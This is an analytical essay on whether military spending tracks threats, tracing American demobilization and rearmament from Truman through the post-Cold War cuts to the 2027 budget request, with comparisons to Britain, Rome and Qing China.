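Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, felt even more strongly about debt. He had spent years paying off the debts of a failed clothing shop rather than declare bankruptcy. The federal debt now stood at 122 percent of national output. He also distrusted professional officers, saying that "No military man knows anything at all about money."

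Truman set military budgets by what officials called the "remainder method". He estimated federal revenue, subtracted what the rest of the government needed, and gave the armed forces what was left. In 1946 he also capped their budget at a third of expected revenue. By 1950 federal debt had fallen to 90 percent of economic output, partly because the economy was growing.

This calculation includes no estimate of any rival's strength. The armed forces also had little other guidance. In November 1945 Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked Secretary of State James Byrnes for the country's foreign policy objectives, so that he could work out how large an army the country needed. Byrnes replied that he could not answer some of the questions as definitely as they would both like. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes that domestic reasons decided military requirements just after the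 war, and that foreign threats played little part.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that military strength tracks threats than it might seem. Families could demand their husbands back because Germany and Japan had surrendered, and Truman could put the debt first because no enemy could attack. Victory allowed voters and budget officials to determine the size of the cuts. Debt had played much the same role in Britain after 1815.

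### Cutting while a new rival formed

That explanation works well for 1945 but less well for the next two years, when relations with the Soviet Union steadily worsened. In March 1946 the Soviet Union was refusing to keep its promise to withdraw its troops from northern Iran, and Byrnes thought American forces were already too weak to play a role in the crisis. By that autumn nobody in Truman's cabinet seriously questioned that Soviet intentions were threatening. In March 1947 Truman told Congress that the United States should support free peoples resisting subjugation, and asked for aid to Greece and Turkey. The law that allowed conscription expired later that month.

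The United States had some good reasons to keep cutting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, by the figures the West accepted, and Western intelligence agencies thought it would need a decade or more to rebuild. If so, the United States had plenty of warning time. The Soviet Union was also demobilizing. The historian David Holloway, whom Ojserkis quotes, found that its forces fell from 11.4 million in May 1945 to 2.9 million by the end of 1947, and that its defence budget roughly halved between 1944 and 1947.

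The United States also responded to the Soviet Union in ways that military budgets don't show. The diplomat George Kennan argued that it should contain Soviet expansion patiently until the Soviet system changed or broke down, and he later insisted that he had never meant this to require a war. On this view, economic aid could achieve much of what would otherwise require armies. The administration asked for $400 million for Greece and Turkey, and then for an estimated $17 billion to rebuild western Europe under the Marshall Plan. By 1949 foreign aid came to $6.5 billion a year, about half as much as military spending. Testing whether the United States responded to threats by looking only at its military effort will therefore understate its response to the Soviet Union.

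### The atomic bomb as a cheap army

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and many Americans thought this made large forces unnecessary. Truman called the bomb the "mainstay" against Soviet expansion in Europe. Clarence Cannon, a Democratic congressman from Missouri, said the bomb, carried by land-based aircraft, was "the only weapon which can ensure protection". Ojserkis considers the monopoly perhaps the most important reason military spending stayed low.

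For the first few years the arsenal was much too small to justify this confidence. The United States had fewer than six bombs in March 1946, and Stalin knew from his spies how few there were. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds and needed a specially modified aircraft. Almost all the scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb had been developed, had left for universities. TROJAN, a war plan of the late 1940s, listed industrial targets in 70 Soviet cities, although Ojserkis notes that the shortage of bombs made some of the plans from this period unrealistic. By the end of 1949 the arsenal had grown to about 250 bombs.

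The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear rival, though it had considered Soviet targets. On 30 August 1945, just after Japan agreed to surrender, the head of the bomb project had a document listing how many bombs it would take to destroy each major Soviet city. But American plans in the following years were for fighting a war if one broke out, not for starting one. When the Soviet Union blockaded the road and rail routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, the United States and Britain supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May.

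It's hard to say how much the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union out of restraint and how much out of weakness. In the early years it had too few bombs to be confident of winning quickly, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of western Europe if war came. Even in 1950, a government review doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep its troops out of western Europe. American experts also thought they had more time, since they did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1952. Any of these reasons could have discouraged even a more aggressive president than Truman from attacking.

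The American atomic monopoly, which allowed the United States to save money on its army, may have made the Soviet Union slower to disarm, as the security dilemma would predict. Ojserkis lists the monopoly among the reasons that Soviet military spending stayed up, and says that Stalin, who doubted that atomic weapons would decide a war, relied on superior conventional forces in central Europe. When Congress reorganized the American armed forces in 1947, Stalin ordered translations of all available material on the new law because he thought it might be a preparation for war.

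### A false start in 1948

The United States began to rearm in the spring of 1948 and then stopped. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February, and Truman wrote in March that the country faced the same situation Britain and France had faced with Hitler in 1938–39. Congress voted extra money for the Air Force, brought back conscription in June and raised the Army's annual budget by almost a third. The Army grew from 538,000 people to about 650,000 in a year.

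Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked for $16.9 billion for the next budget, but Truman cut this to about $14.2 billion. After a recession reduced tax revenue, Truman lowered the limit to about $13 billion in June 1949. With so little money, planners could not promise to hold western Europe at the Rhine. They felt unable to show the European allies their actual war plan, which would have revealed how unprepared the United States was, so they used a longer-range plan for a possible war in 1957 instead.

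Truman kept cutting military spending after American officials learned in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and after the Communists, who had won the Chinese civil war, proclaimed a new government in Beijing in October. A supporter of threat-tracking could say that he was cutting because the Berlin blockade had ended in May, but that does not account for these new threats. When Congress voted about $736 million more for the Air Force than he wanted, he refused to spend it. In May 1950, according to Ojserkis, he sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal since 1945 and asked his new defense secretary, Louis Johnson, to look for another half a billion dollars in savings.

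The Office of the Secretary of Defense subtitles its chapters on these three budgets "Rearmament Begins", "Rearmament Levels Off" and "Rearmament Aborted". The chapters describe a government that cut military spending even though it believed it had a dangerous rival. This is the best evidence in the American case against the idea that military spending tracks threats. It doesn't support the idea that spending persists either, because spending did not stay high.

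### What NSC-68 argued

The Soviet test did persuade Truman, in January 1950, to approve work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb and to order a review of American strategy. Ten officials, led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, wrote the review. Truman received their report, known as NSC-68, in April.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) prints long extracts from NSC 68, the report that argued for rearming. The report described the Soviet Union as driven by "a new fanatic faith" and determined to dominate the world. But its argument depended mainly on a Central Intelligence Agency estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The report argued that once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, it might be tempted to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so two large atomic arsenals might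 encourage a war rather than prevent one.

NSC-68 also argued that more atomic bombs would not be enough. With weak conventional forces, the United States could answer a small Soviet advance only by starting an all-out war or by doing nothing. The paper therefore called for a larger army, navy and air force, as well as more atomic weapons, before 1954.

This reasoning falls between responding to an actual rival and insuring against a hypothetical one. The Soviet Union had the bomb, but the danger that justified the build-up was an arsenal it had not yet built. The United States already had about 250 bombs.

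NSC-68 deliberately left out the cost. Its drafters privately thought about $40 billion a year would be right, three times Truman's limit. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of top government". But Truman asked for programmes and prices, and said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". His budget officials believed the paper exaggerated the Soviet threat.

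### What Korea made possible

On 25 June 1950 North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea. Truman sent American troops to defend the South and in September approved NSC-68. Defence appropriations, the money Congress authorizes for the armed forces, rose from $14.2 billion for fiscal 1950 to $47.3 billion for 1951 and $59.9 billion for 1952. They more than quadrupled in two years, or nearly quadrupled after adjusting for inflation.

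Military spending might have risen somewhat even without the Korean War. The Air & Space Forces Association notes that in April Johnson had asked for an extra $300 million for aircraft, and that a Senate subcommittee wanted to raise the whole budget to $15.6 billion. It concludes that Truman would probably have accepted a moderate build-up based on NSC-68. Ojserkis doubts there would have been any arms build-up without Korea or something like it.

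Truman gave conflicting answers about whether the United States would have rearmed without the Korean War. In 1951, when he was asking Congress for money, he said that the country should and would have rearmed anyway, though on a smaller scale. In January 1953, as he was leaving office, he told a journalist that the invasion of South Korea was Stalin's greatest mistake, because without it the United States would have "completely disarmed" as it did after the First World War. The second answer is exaggerated, since the country still had about 1.45 million people in uniform when the war began, but it fits his conduct in May 1950 much better than the first. NSC-68 had made the case for rearmament and roughly outlined a plan, but nearly all of the money came because of the war.

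### Soviet strength or Soviet intentions?

Some of the money paid for fighting in Korea, but much of the build-up had little to do with that war. The United States sent combat divisions to Germany, where it had kept a single division for occupation duty, and expanded the bomber force intended to attack the Soviet Union. It also began a chain of radar stations across the Arctic and helped turn the North Atlantic alliance, until then largely a written commitment, into an organized military force. Ojserkis argues that Truman's main fear was a Soviet attack in central Europe.

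Soviet forces in Europe could not have grown much between May, when Truman was looking for savings, and July. American officials already believed these forces were enormous. In 1948 Army intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 4.1 million troops and 175 divisions, and could expand to 320 divisions within 30 days. Truman kept cutting the budget for two years while receiving estimates like these.

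The officials had changed their minds about what the Soviet Union was willing to do. In February 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it "improbable" that the Soviet Union would deliberately start a war with the United States. By January 1951 Stuart Symington, who headed a government planning board and had long supported a larger Air Force, was asking, "Who doubts any longer that the Soviets will attack when ready?" Stalin had let North Korea invade South Korea in June 1950, and many Americans inferred that he might do the same in Germany.

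On the evidence available now, that inference was probably wrong and the earlier American view of Soviet intentions was more accurate. Ojserkis concludes that the Soviet Union was not preparing for war in the late 1940s. It was extending the Moscow metro and planning new housing, its economy was too weak for a long war, and it was still fighting partisans in Ukraine and the Baltic states.

The estimates of Soviet strength were also too high. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calls the 1948 figures "greatly exaggerated". Later estimates for that year range from 2.5 to 2.9 million troops, although the higher figure may leave out border guards and similar forces. Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones, and some existed largely on paper. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, recalled that only about a third of the divisions were anywhere near ready to fight.

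Ojserkis accepts most of these corrections but still thinks the Soviet Union could have overrun western Europe. A third of 175 divisions is about 58, and western Europe had only 11 to oppose them in the summer of 1950. The gap looks smaller in troop numbers. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista counted about 800,000 Western troops on the continent in 1947–48, while Soviet troops also had to cover Central Asia and the Far East. Ojserkis answers that most of the Western troops were conscripts without the tanks or aircraft for a major war. He is probably right that the Soviet Union had the advantage, but that advantage lay more in equipment and organization than in the huge numbers that alarmed Washington.

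The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb about three years sooner than American experts expected, so the experts were not simply inflating every threat to get more money.

The idea that states arm in response to threats explains the rearmament reasonably well if threats include what people believe about a rival's intentions, but it has to allow for a long delay. American officials saw the Soviet Union as hostile by 1946 but did not fund a large build-up until 1950, much as Britain had taken most of the 1840s to respond to France. Both governments were short of money and put off rearming until something frightened them.

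The United States did not demobilize to its old level when the fighting in Korea stopped. Ojserkis finds that military spending settled at a high level in 1953 and 1954, and that later presidents could change the commitments of 1950–51 only at the margins. Spending may have stayed high because of a ratchet effect, or because the Soviet Union was still building up its own forces. By 1955 the United States had about 450 bases in 36 countries. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought the United States had acquired them because it read too much into Communist aims. American troops were still in Germany and Korea after the Soviet Union collapsed.

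## What did the United States give up after the Soviet collapse?

Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the United States cut its armed forces and its military budget by about a third each. The cuts began while the Soviet Union was still a rival and took more than a decade. After 1945, by contrast, the United States released nearly nine-tenths of its troops in 22 months.

### The size of the cut

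Most figures in this table come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). The defence burden comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003), and the share of world spending from Higgs. "Budget" here means the money Congress allows the Pentagon to commit in a year, some of which it pays out much later.

| Measure | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Change |
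|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | 2.24 million (1987) | 1.45 million (2000) | down 35% |
| Four largest parts of the budget, 2025 dollars | $766 billion (1985) | $499 billion (1998) | down 35% |
| Defence burden | 6.2% (1986) | 3.0% (2000) | down by half |
| Whole budget against the 1948–89 average | 34% above (1985) | about 13% below (1998) | from above average to below |
| Share of world military spending | 30% (1985) | 36% (1999) | up 6 points |

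The four largest parts of the budget, personnel, operations and maintenance, weapons purchases, and research, made up 96 percent of the total in 1985. By 2000 their combined total had recovered slightly, to $526 billion.

Military spending as a share of output fell furthest, but mostly because the economy grew by about 60 percent between 1986 and 2000. If the economy had stayed at its 1986 size, the same military spending in 2000 would have been nearly 5 percent of output rather than 3 percent.

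The case that the United States disarmed looks weaker when its 1990s budgets are compared with the Cold War average. The 1998 budget, the lowest of the decade, was roughly $517 billion in 2025 dollars, slightly more than the Cold War budgets of 1955 ($496 billion) and 1975 ($505 billion). The history of the peace dividend mentioned earlier puts the low point of the 1990s level with the Cold War average rather than 13 percent below it. Some of the difference probably comes from the inflation adjustment. The Pentagon's method accounts for military pay, which has risen faster than most prices, so it makes old budgets look bigger.

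Higgs found a rising share of world spending, whereas Walker found a fall for the 1990s alone. Part of the difference is probably that Higgs's figures cover the whole of the Soviet decline. The data are also weakest for the period that matters most, and SIPRI (2026) gives no world total for 1991 because it has no Soviet figure for that year.

### Cuts before the collapse

The U.S. military budget, adjusted for inflation, fell in every fiscal year from 1986 to 1991. About a quarter of the eventual cut had happened by the end of September 1989, six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened and more than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

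The armed forces had not asked for these cuts. *Strategy, Forces and Budgets* (Snider, 1993), an Army War College study that draws on interviews with officials, reports that the strategy Admiral William Crowe left when he stepped down as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1989 still focused on Soviet military power. The strategy called for spending to grow by 2 percent a year after inflation until 1994.

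General Colin Powell, who succeeded Crowe that October, thought this was unrealistic. A few months earlier he had told Army colleagues that public support for high military spending had been weakening since about 1986. He blamed the growing national debt, problems at home and scandals over weapons contracts, and said Congress had started cutting "before Gorbachev".

Powell was exaggerating a little. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985, the two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by early 1989. The members of Congress who cut the budget in those years could see that the Soviet Union was becoming less hostile, though its forces were still enormous. Debt and a shrinking threat therefore both encouraged cuts, as they had in Britain after 1815, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. But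 some of the cuts came before the Soviet collapse, so the collapse can't explain the whole peace dividend.

### What the forces lost

The first two columns of figures in the next table come from Snider. The third shows what the Clinton administration planned in 1993, according to *The Pentagon's Fraudulent Bottom-Up Review* (Isenberg 1994), a hostile study from the Cato Institute.

| | 1990 | Bush plan for 1995 | Clinton plan for 1999 |
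|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Active fighter wings | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| Navy ships | 545 | 451 | 346 |
| Aircraft carriers | 13 | 12 | 12, one of them in reserve |
| Strategic bombers | 268 | 181 | up to 185 |

The Army and the Air Force gave up nearly half of their main active combat units. The Navy gave up more than a third of its ships but kept all but one of its carriers, which let the United States send air power almost anywhere.

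The cuts also fell unevenly across the budget. Funding for weapons purchases fell by two-thirds between 1985 and 1997, while research funding fell by only about a sixth. Britain did nearly the reverse after 1815, when it dismissed its crews but kept building and repairing ships. The United States could cut purchases for a while because it had bought so much in the early 1980s. Continuing research was a sensible precaution because it would let the country buy better weapons later if a new rival appeared.

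Spending on operations and maintenance, which covers fuel, repairs, training, bases and civilian staff, fell by only 4 percent after inflation between 1987 and 2000, while the number of people on active duty fell by 35 percent. This spending therefore rose by about half per active-duty member, from $99,000 to $147,000 in 2025 dollars. A good deal of the military spending that continued after the Cold War paid for a smaller force that cost more per person to run, rather than a larger force than the threat required.

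### The Base Force

During the Cold War, American planners had sized their forces mainly against Soviet ones. Powell instead asked his staff what it would take "for the United States to remain a superpower" once the Cold War was over. They could answer that without naming an enemy, because the question was about keeping the country's position.

His staff's work led to the Base Force, a plan to cut the active forces by about a quarter by 1995. The administration of President George H. W. Bush had largely settled the plan by the summer of 1990, and Bush announced the cut on 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait.

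Snider describes a strategy with four elements. Nuclear deterrence carried over from the Cold War, since the Soviet arsenal still existed. "Forward presence" meant keeping some forces overseas to reassure allies, and "crisis response" meant being able to send troops quickly to whichever region needed them. Reconstitution was the ability to form new fighting units and restart arms production on a large scale.

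Officials hoped that reconstitution, the ability to rebuild forces, would "forestall any potential adversary from competing militarily with the United States". This should cost far less than dissuading rivals with an army that already exists. But Snider found that planners also had a domestic reason for the idea, which was that the reserve forces were large, had powerful political allies, and needed a new mission.

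Planners did not design the Base Force around a single adversary. They expected the Soviet Union's ability to fight abroad to keep declining, but they didn't know what would become of the country, and they expected trouble from regional powers they could not yet identify.

Nobody in the administration seems to have thought of this as disarming. Snider found no public statement in which an official used the word "demobilization," and nobody he interviewed volunteered it. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, liked to quote James Forrestal's 1948 complaint that the United States had scrapped its war machine after beating Germany and Japan and then had to rebuild it. Powell wanted to cut more than many of his colleagues did. He said that when he arrived at the Pentagon, the services gave him plenty of evidence that they did not need to cut.

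### The leaked guidance of 1992

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, officials under Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's head of policy, circulated a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance. The guidance is classified and tells the armed services what to prepare for. The New York Times published excerpts of the draft in March.

The draft's first objective was to "prevent the re-emergence of a new rival", in the former Soviet Union or elsewhere, that could threaten the United States as the Soviet Union had. It also discussed how to discourage "other advanced industrial countries" from challenging American leadership, a phrase that people in Germany and Japan could reasonably take to mean them. The newspaper had reported in February on hypothetical wars that Pentagon planners were using. Some involved attacks by Iraq and North Korea, and one was against a fictional new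 superpower that was left unnamed.

After an outcry, Cheney's officials rewrote the guidance. The final text, which Cheney approved that spring, no longer made preventing a new rival the first objective and included much more about working with allies. In January 1993 he published a version called the *Regional Defense Strategy*, which aimed to stop any hostile power from dominating a region that mattered to the United States, as a way to prevent a new global threat.

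The leaked draft, often cited as proof that the United States kept its forces to prevent rivals from arising, is good evidence of what some senior officials wanted but weaker evidence of policy, because the government withdrew the wording. It also can't explain the size of the force, because the Bush administration had settled on the Base Force in 1990, more than a year before the draft. Preventing rivals was at most one of several reasons for that force, and the draft stated it much more bluntly than officials usually did in public.

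### Two regional wars

President Bill Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, published the Bottom-Up Review in September 1993. The review required American forces to be able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Its examples were an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea.

This looks like a partial return to matching forces to actual threats. Iraq and North Korea were real and hostile, and the review's defenders reasonably argued for preparing to fight both at once. If one war tied up most American forces, the other country might attack. But the review also described the forces for a second war as a hedge against the possibility that a future enemy would prove stronger than expected.

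Isenberg thought officials had started from the forces they wanted and then looked for enemies. He points out that planners assumed each regional enemy would have 400,000 to 750,000 troops and 2,000 to 4,000 tanks, roughly the size of the Iraqi army the United States had just beaten easily. Aspin himself had written in 1992 that Iraq's divisions were badly under strength in the Gulf War, with only about 183,000 troops left when the ground fighting began. William Perry, who replaced Aspin in 1994, told a Senate committee that it was "entirely implausible that we would ever fight two wars at once".

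An earlier version of the review called for 12 active Army divisions and 12 active carriers. The final version had 10 and 11, though Isenberg notes that the planners' view of the threat had not changed between the two versions. Aspin admitted that he had carried out the review to meet the president's budget targets. This is much like Truman's "remainder method", and it counts against the idea that planners worked out what two wars would require and then asked for that amount.

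Isenberg presents all this as evidence of a bloated military, but the budget kept the force smaller than planners thought the danger required. If the Pentagon was inflating the threat to protect its forces, it only partly succeeded. The Clinton plan would cost $104 billion less over five years than Bush's projected budgets, a cut of about 8 percent.

### Planning without a named enemy

Under President George W. Bush, the Pentagon stopped planning around particular countries. The Quadrennial Defense Review, which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld signed on 30 September 2001, called for a "capabilities-based" approach, in which planners would think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it might be or where a war might occur. Officials had done most of the work on the review before the terrorist attacks of 11 September.

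The White House had disowned dissuasion in 1992, but it was now one of the review's four official aims, along with reassuring allies, deterring attacks, and defeating an enemy if deterrence failed. The review warned that a military competitor with large resources might emerge in Asia. It did not name a country, but most readers took this to mean China.

Planning around possible methods of attack has some merit, since two of the largest surprises of the previous sixty years, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 2001, came in a form few planners had expected. But a list of such methods has no natural end, and it doesn't shrink when an enemy disappears. Canning's remark about ordering more locks has the same problem.

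The active force stayed almost the same size. The 2001 review kept ten active Army divisions and twelve carriers, the same as the Bottom-Up Review, although it no longer used Iraq and North Korea to justify them.

### Did the money outlast the threat?

Lawrence Korb calculated in 1994 that Clinton's plans would keep military spending at 85 percent of its Cold War average. Isenberg and other critics cited this as evidence that the United States was paying for a Cold War without an enemy. Korb's figure was about right; in the Pentagon's later tables, the 1998 budget was roughly 87 percent of the 1948–89 average. He was also right that Clinton would spend more than Richard Nixon had two decades earlier.

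But Higgs's figures show that other countries together spent nearly twice as much as the United States in 1999, which contradicts Korb's further claim that the United States would soon spend more than the rest of the world combined.

The 85 percent figure is also weaker evidence than critics wanted. The Cold War average includes very lean years before the Korean War as well as two large wars, and leaving out 1948–50 alone would lower the 1998 figure to about 83 percent. The money also paid for a much smaller force than during the Cold War. In 2000, the armed forces had 1.45 million people on active duty, fewer than in any year since 1948.

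Defenders of the spending said the Soviet Union had never been the only reason for American forces. According to Snider, officials in 1990 cited regional threats, American interests around the world, the need to lead and uncertainty about the Soviet future. The Gulf War seemed to prove them right within months. Some members of Congress, such as the Democratic senator John Glenn, thought the cuts were going too far and too fast.

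One way to decide between these reasons is to see what happened to the forces when one of them went away. A force built for regional wars should shrink if a regional enemy disappears. The best opportunity to check this came in 2003, when the United States overthrew the Iraqi government, removing one of the two enemies in the Bottom-Up Review. But the United States then had to occupy Iraq, which kept the Army busy for years, so we can't tell whether losing that enemy would otherwise have led to a smaller force.

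Robert Borosage, a critic whom Isenberg quotes, traced the Navy's requirement for twelve aircraft carriers to the Second World War. During much of the Cold War, the Navy said it needed twelve to protect the sea lanes from the Soviet Union. Aspin accepted in 1993 that nobody now challenged the United States at sea, but the Navy said it needed the same number to show the flag and respond to crises. If a force stays the same size when its justification changes completely, the justification probably doesn't determine the size. This doesn't apply to the Army, which lost eight of its 18 active divisions.

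Clinton's plan included a third Seawolf submarine, a type the Navy had designed to hunt Soviet submarines. The administration wanted it in order to keep two shipyards capable of building nuclear vessels. Isenberg called this welfare for defence companies, but it could also have been prudent, since a closed shipyard takes many years to replace. To judge the decision, one would need to compare the cost of keeping the yard with the cost and delay of reopening one, and find out whether officials made that comparison before they decided.

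The critics' strongest argument was that a new threat on the Soviet scale would take years to emerge. Aspin said that the Soviet military machine, like Humpty Dumpty, could not be put back together. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, thought there was almost no chance of another threat on that scale within 15 years. The forecast was correct, since no such threat existed in 2008, and the United States would have had time to rebuild quite a lot.

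Over a longer period the defenders look better. China now spends more on its military than any country except the United States. According to SIPRI, its spending has risen for 31 years in a row, so the rise began in the mid-1990s, when the American lead was greatest. The defenders can take some comfort that the hypothetical rival eventually appeared, and the critics that the American lead didn't dissuade it.

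### Did the allies cut more?

In the 1990s, America's defence burden generally fell at least as much, proportionally, as its allies' did, though people often say the allies took a larger peace dividend. By NATO's figures, Britain's burden fell from about 4.5 percent of GDP in the late 1980s to 2.5 percent in 2000. Germany's halved, from 3 percent to 1.5, as the American burden did. The average for NATO's European members fell by about a third, from 3.1 to 2.1 percent.

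Troop numbers followed a similar pattern. American active-duty forces shrank by 32 percent between 1990 and 2000. Britain's armed forces shrank by the same proportion, from about 306,000 people to about 208,000. In the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunite, Germany agreed to limit its forces to 370,000, when West Germany alone had nearly half a million.

Russia cut far more than any of them. Isenberg reports that President Boris Yeltsin's government proposed a military budget of $22 billion for 1994, down from $47 billion the year before. The Russian army then had more officers than enlisted soldiers, and the navy was laying up three of its five carriers for lack of money. By the end of the decade Russia was probably spending around a tenth of what the Soviet Union had spent in the late 1980s, although converting roubles into dollars for those years takes a lot of guesswork. Russia was a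 defeated rival with a ruined economy, so its disarmament is weak evidence of what secure states choose to do.

The gap in military spending between the United States and its allies opened after 2001. The United States raised its spending sharply, while European spending gradually fell as a share of output for another decade or more. By 2016, according to SIPRI, the United States spent 3.4 percent of its output on its military, Britain 2.0 percent and Germany 1.1 percent.

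The allies may have spent less on their own forces because the United States spent more and they trusted it to defend them. Isenberg complained in 1994 that the United States planned to keep about 100,000 troops in Europe and 98,000 in East Asia, and called this a subsidy for rich countries. South Korea, whose economy was twelve times the size of North Korea's, could presumably have afforded to do more for its own defense.

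But the Soviet threat had been closer to Germany than to the United States, so Germany would have cut its forces when that threat ended, whatever the United States did. To show that allies were relying on American spending, one would want a case where the American commitment weakened and the threat stayed the same.

European military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025 and has doubled since 2016. SIPRI attributes the rise mainly to the war between Russia and Ukraine and to doubts about whether the United States would still defend its allies. The threat grew while the American commitment became less certain, so their effects on spending are hard to separate. Germany's military spending passed 2 percent of GDP in 2025 for the first time since 1990, which suggests that its long disarmament was reversible once it had a reason to rearm.

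### Spending since 2001

American military spending began to recover before the September 11 attacks of 2001. The four largest parts of the military budget grew by about 5 percent after inflation between 1998 and 2000, although no new great rival had appeared and the 1999 war over Kosovo was short. This small increase fits the idea that military spending persists after a rival collapses better than the idea that it rises and falls with threats.

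The military budget then grew much more, by about a third after inflation between 2001 and 2005, because the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. These enemies were identifiable, but neither was a rival that could challenge American power, and Iraq turned out not to have the weapons of mass destruction that the American government had given as its main reason for invading. The number of people on active duty hardly changed, at about 1.45 million in both 2001 and 2005.

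After inflation, the 2025 defence budget request was about 50 percent larger than the 2001 budget and 9 percent above the 1985 peak. But because the economy had also grown, defence spending as a share of GDP was almost the same as in 2001, at 3.1 percent by SIPRI's figures. Whether the United States has rearmed since the 1990s therefore depends on whether rearmament is measured by spending after inflation or by share of GDP.

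In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its military, a third of the world's $2,887 billion. That was slightly more than the next six countries combined and about 1.8 times what China and Russia spent together, so in spending, at least, the United States meets the old British two-power standard. But its lead over China is shrinking, from 3.2 times China's spending in 2024 to 2.8 times in 2025.

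Some of that change is temporary. American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025 mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending. From 2016 to 2025, American spending rose by 11 percent after inflation, while China's rose by 62 percent and Russia's by 96 percent. If the United States was responding to these rivals, it was responding slowly, and that decade alone gives no reason to think it was arming against threats that did not exist.

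The budgets since then are harder to explain this way. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026 was about $1,009 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF USSF Almanac* (2026), partly because Congress approved roughly $150 billion in extra military money through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. For fiscal 2027, President Donald Trump asked for $1.5 trillion, of which $1.45 trillion is for the Pentagon. After inflation, the Pentagon's portion would exceed the Korean War peak of 1952 by more than half.

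The official reasons are broad. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) opens its *Budget Overview, Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) with Trump's statement that "these very troubled and dangerous times" called for the higher figure. He names no rival there. In the department's *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members, Modernization*, its head, Pete Hegseth, says that America's enemies have grown stronger while earlier governments underinvested, and that the aim is to "expand American military dominance for decades to come". Most of the rivals that such a lead would guard against over that period are hypothetical.

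Trump announced the $1.5 trillion figure in January 2026, before the United States went to war with Iran, so the war doesn't account for the request. Scripps News' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defense budget, proposes cuts to programs at home* reports that the Pentagon proposed a separate $200 billion for the fighting and for replacing the munitions used in it.

China is the threat most likely to explain the increase. SIPRI lists deterring China among the main goals of American strategy, and the United States is paying for new submarines partly for that purpose. But China's military spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025, while American officials describe the 2027 request as a 42 percent increase. The United States may be responding all at once to a danger that built up over many years, as Truman did in 1950, or it may be using a real rival to justify a budget it wants for other reasons. We can't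 tell which from the size of the request alone.

Congress may not approve the $1.5 trillion defense request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's spending committee has proposed nearly $1.1 trillion and that the administration wants another $350 billion through reconciliation. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that the reconciliation bill appears to be at a dead end. The House and Senate have not agreed on a total, and they face an 11 December deadline to avoid a government shutdown.

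## Do other dominant powers show the same pattern?

Britain in 1918, the United States in 1865, Rome in 31 BC and Qing China in the 1750s each outlasted a great rival. Britain, the United States and Rome then cut their forces by half or more. China kept about as many soldiers as before, but they became worse at fighting.

| Power and beaten rival | Forces before | Forces after | Rivals that remained | What followed |
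|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain; Germany, 1918 | £334 million spent on the navy (1918) | £54 million (1923) | Japan, and the United States as a friendly competitor | Rearmament in the 1930s, war in 1939 |
| United States; the Confederacy, 1865 | About 1 million soldiers, nearly 700 naval vessels | About 27,000 soldiers (1880), about 50 ships in service (1870) | Britain in Canada, France briefly in Mexico | No war with a foreign power until 1898 |
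| Rome; Mark Antony, 31 BC | About 60 legions | 28 legions | Parthia | Wars of conquest, then a heavy defeat in Germany in AD 9 |
| Qing China; the Zunghars, 1750s | About 800,000 soldiers | About the same, or slightly more | Russia, at peace by treaty | Frontier wars, rebellions, defeat by Britain in 1839–42 |

The Roman and Chinese figures are rough, because the surviving records count legions and paid posts better than they count men.

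### Britain after the German fleet

In November 1918 the German battle fleet sailed into British custody, and its crews sank most of the ships the following June. British naval spending fell from £334 million in 1918 to £54 million in 1923 (DesRosiers 1966, *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*). That was slightly more than the £49 million spent in 1913, but prices had risen by about three-quarters, so the navy could buy roughly a third less than before the war.

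The navy also ended up with fewer people than before the war. Its request to Parliament for 1919–20, printed in *British Navy Estimates*, still allowed for 280,000 officers and men, compared with 151,000 in 1914–15, but by early 1922 it was asking for about 121,600. Meanwhile, total government spending was four times its 1913 level, and the armed forces' share had dropped from 41 percent to 14. The war had permanently enlarged the British state but not its armed forces, as Peacock and Wiseman's figures also suggest.

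In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war for ten years and would not need an army to send abroad for one. Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, says this Ten-Year Rule, as it was later called, was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, balance his budget.

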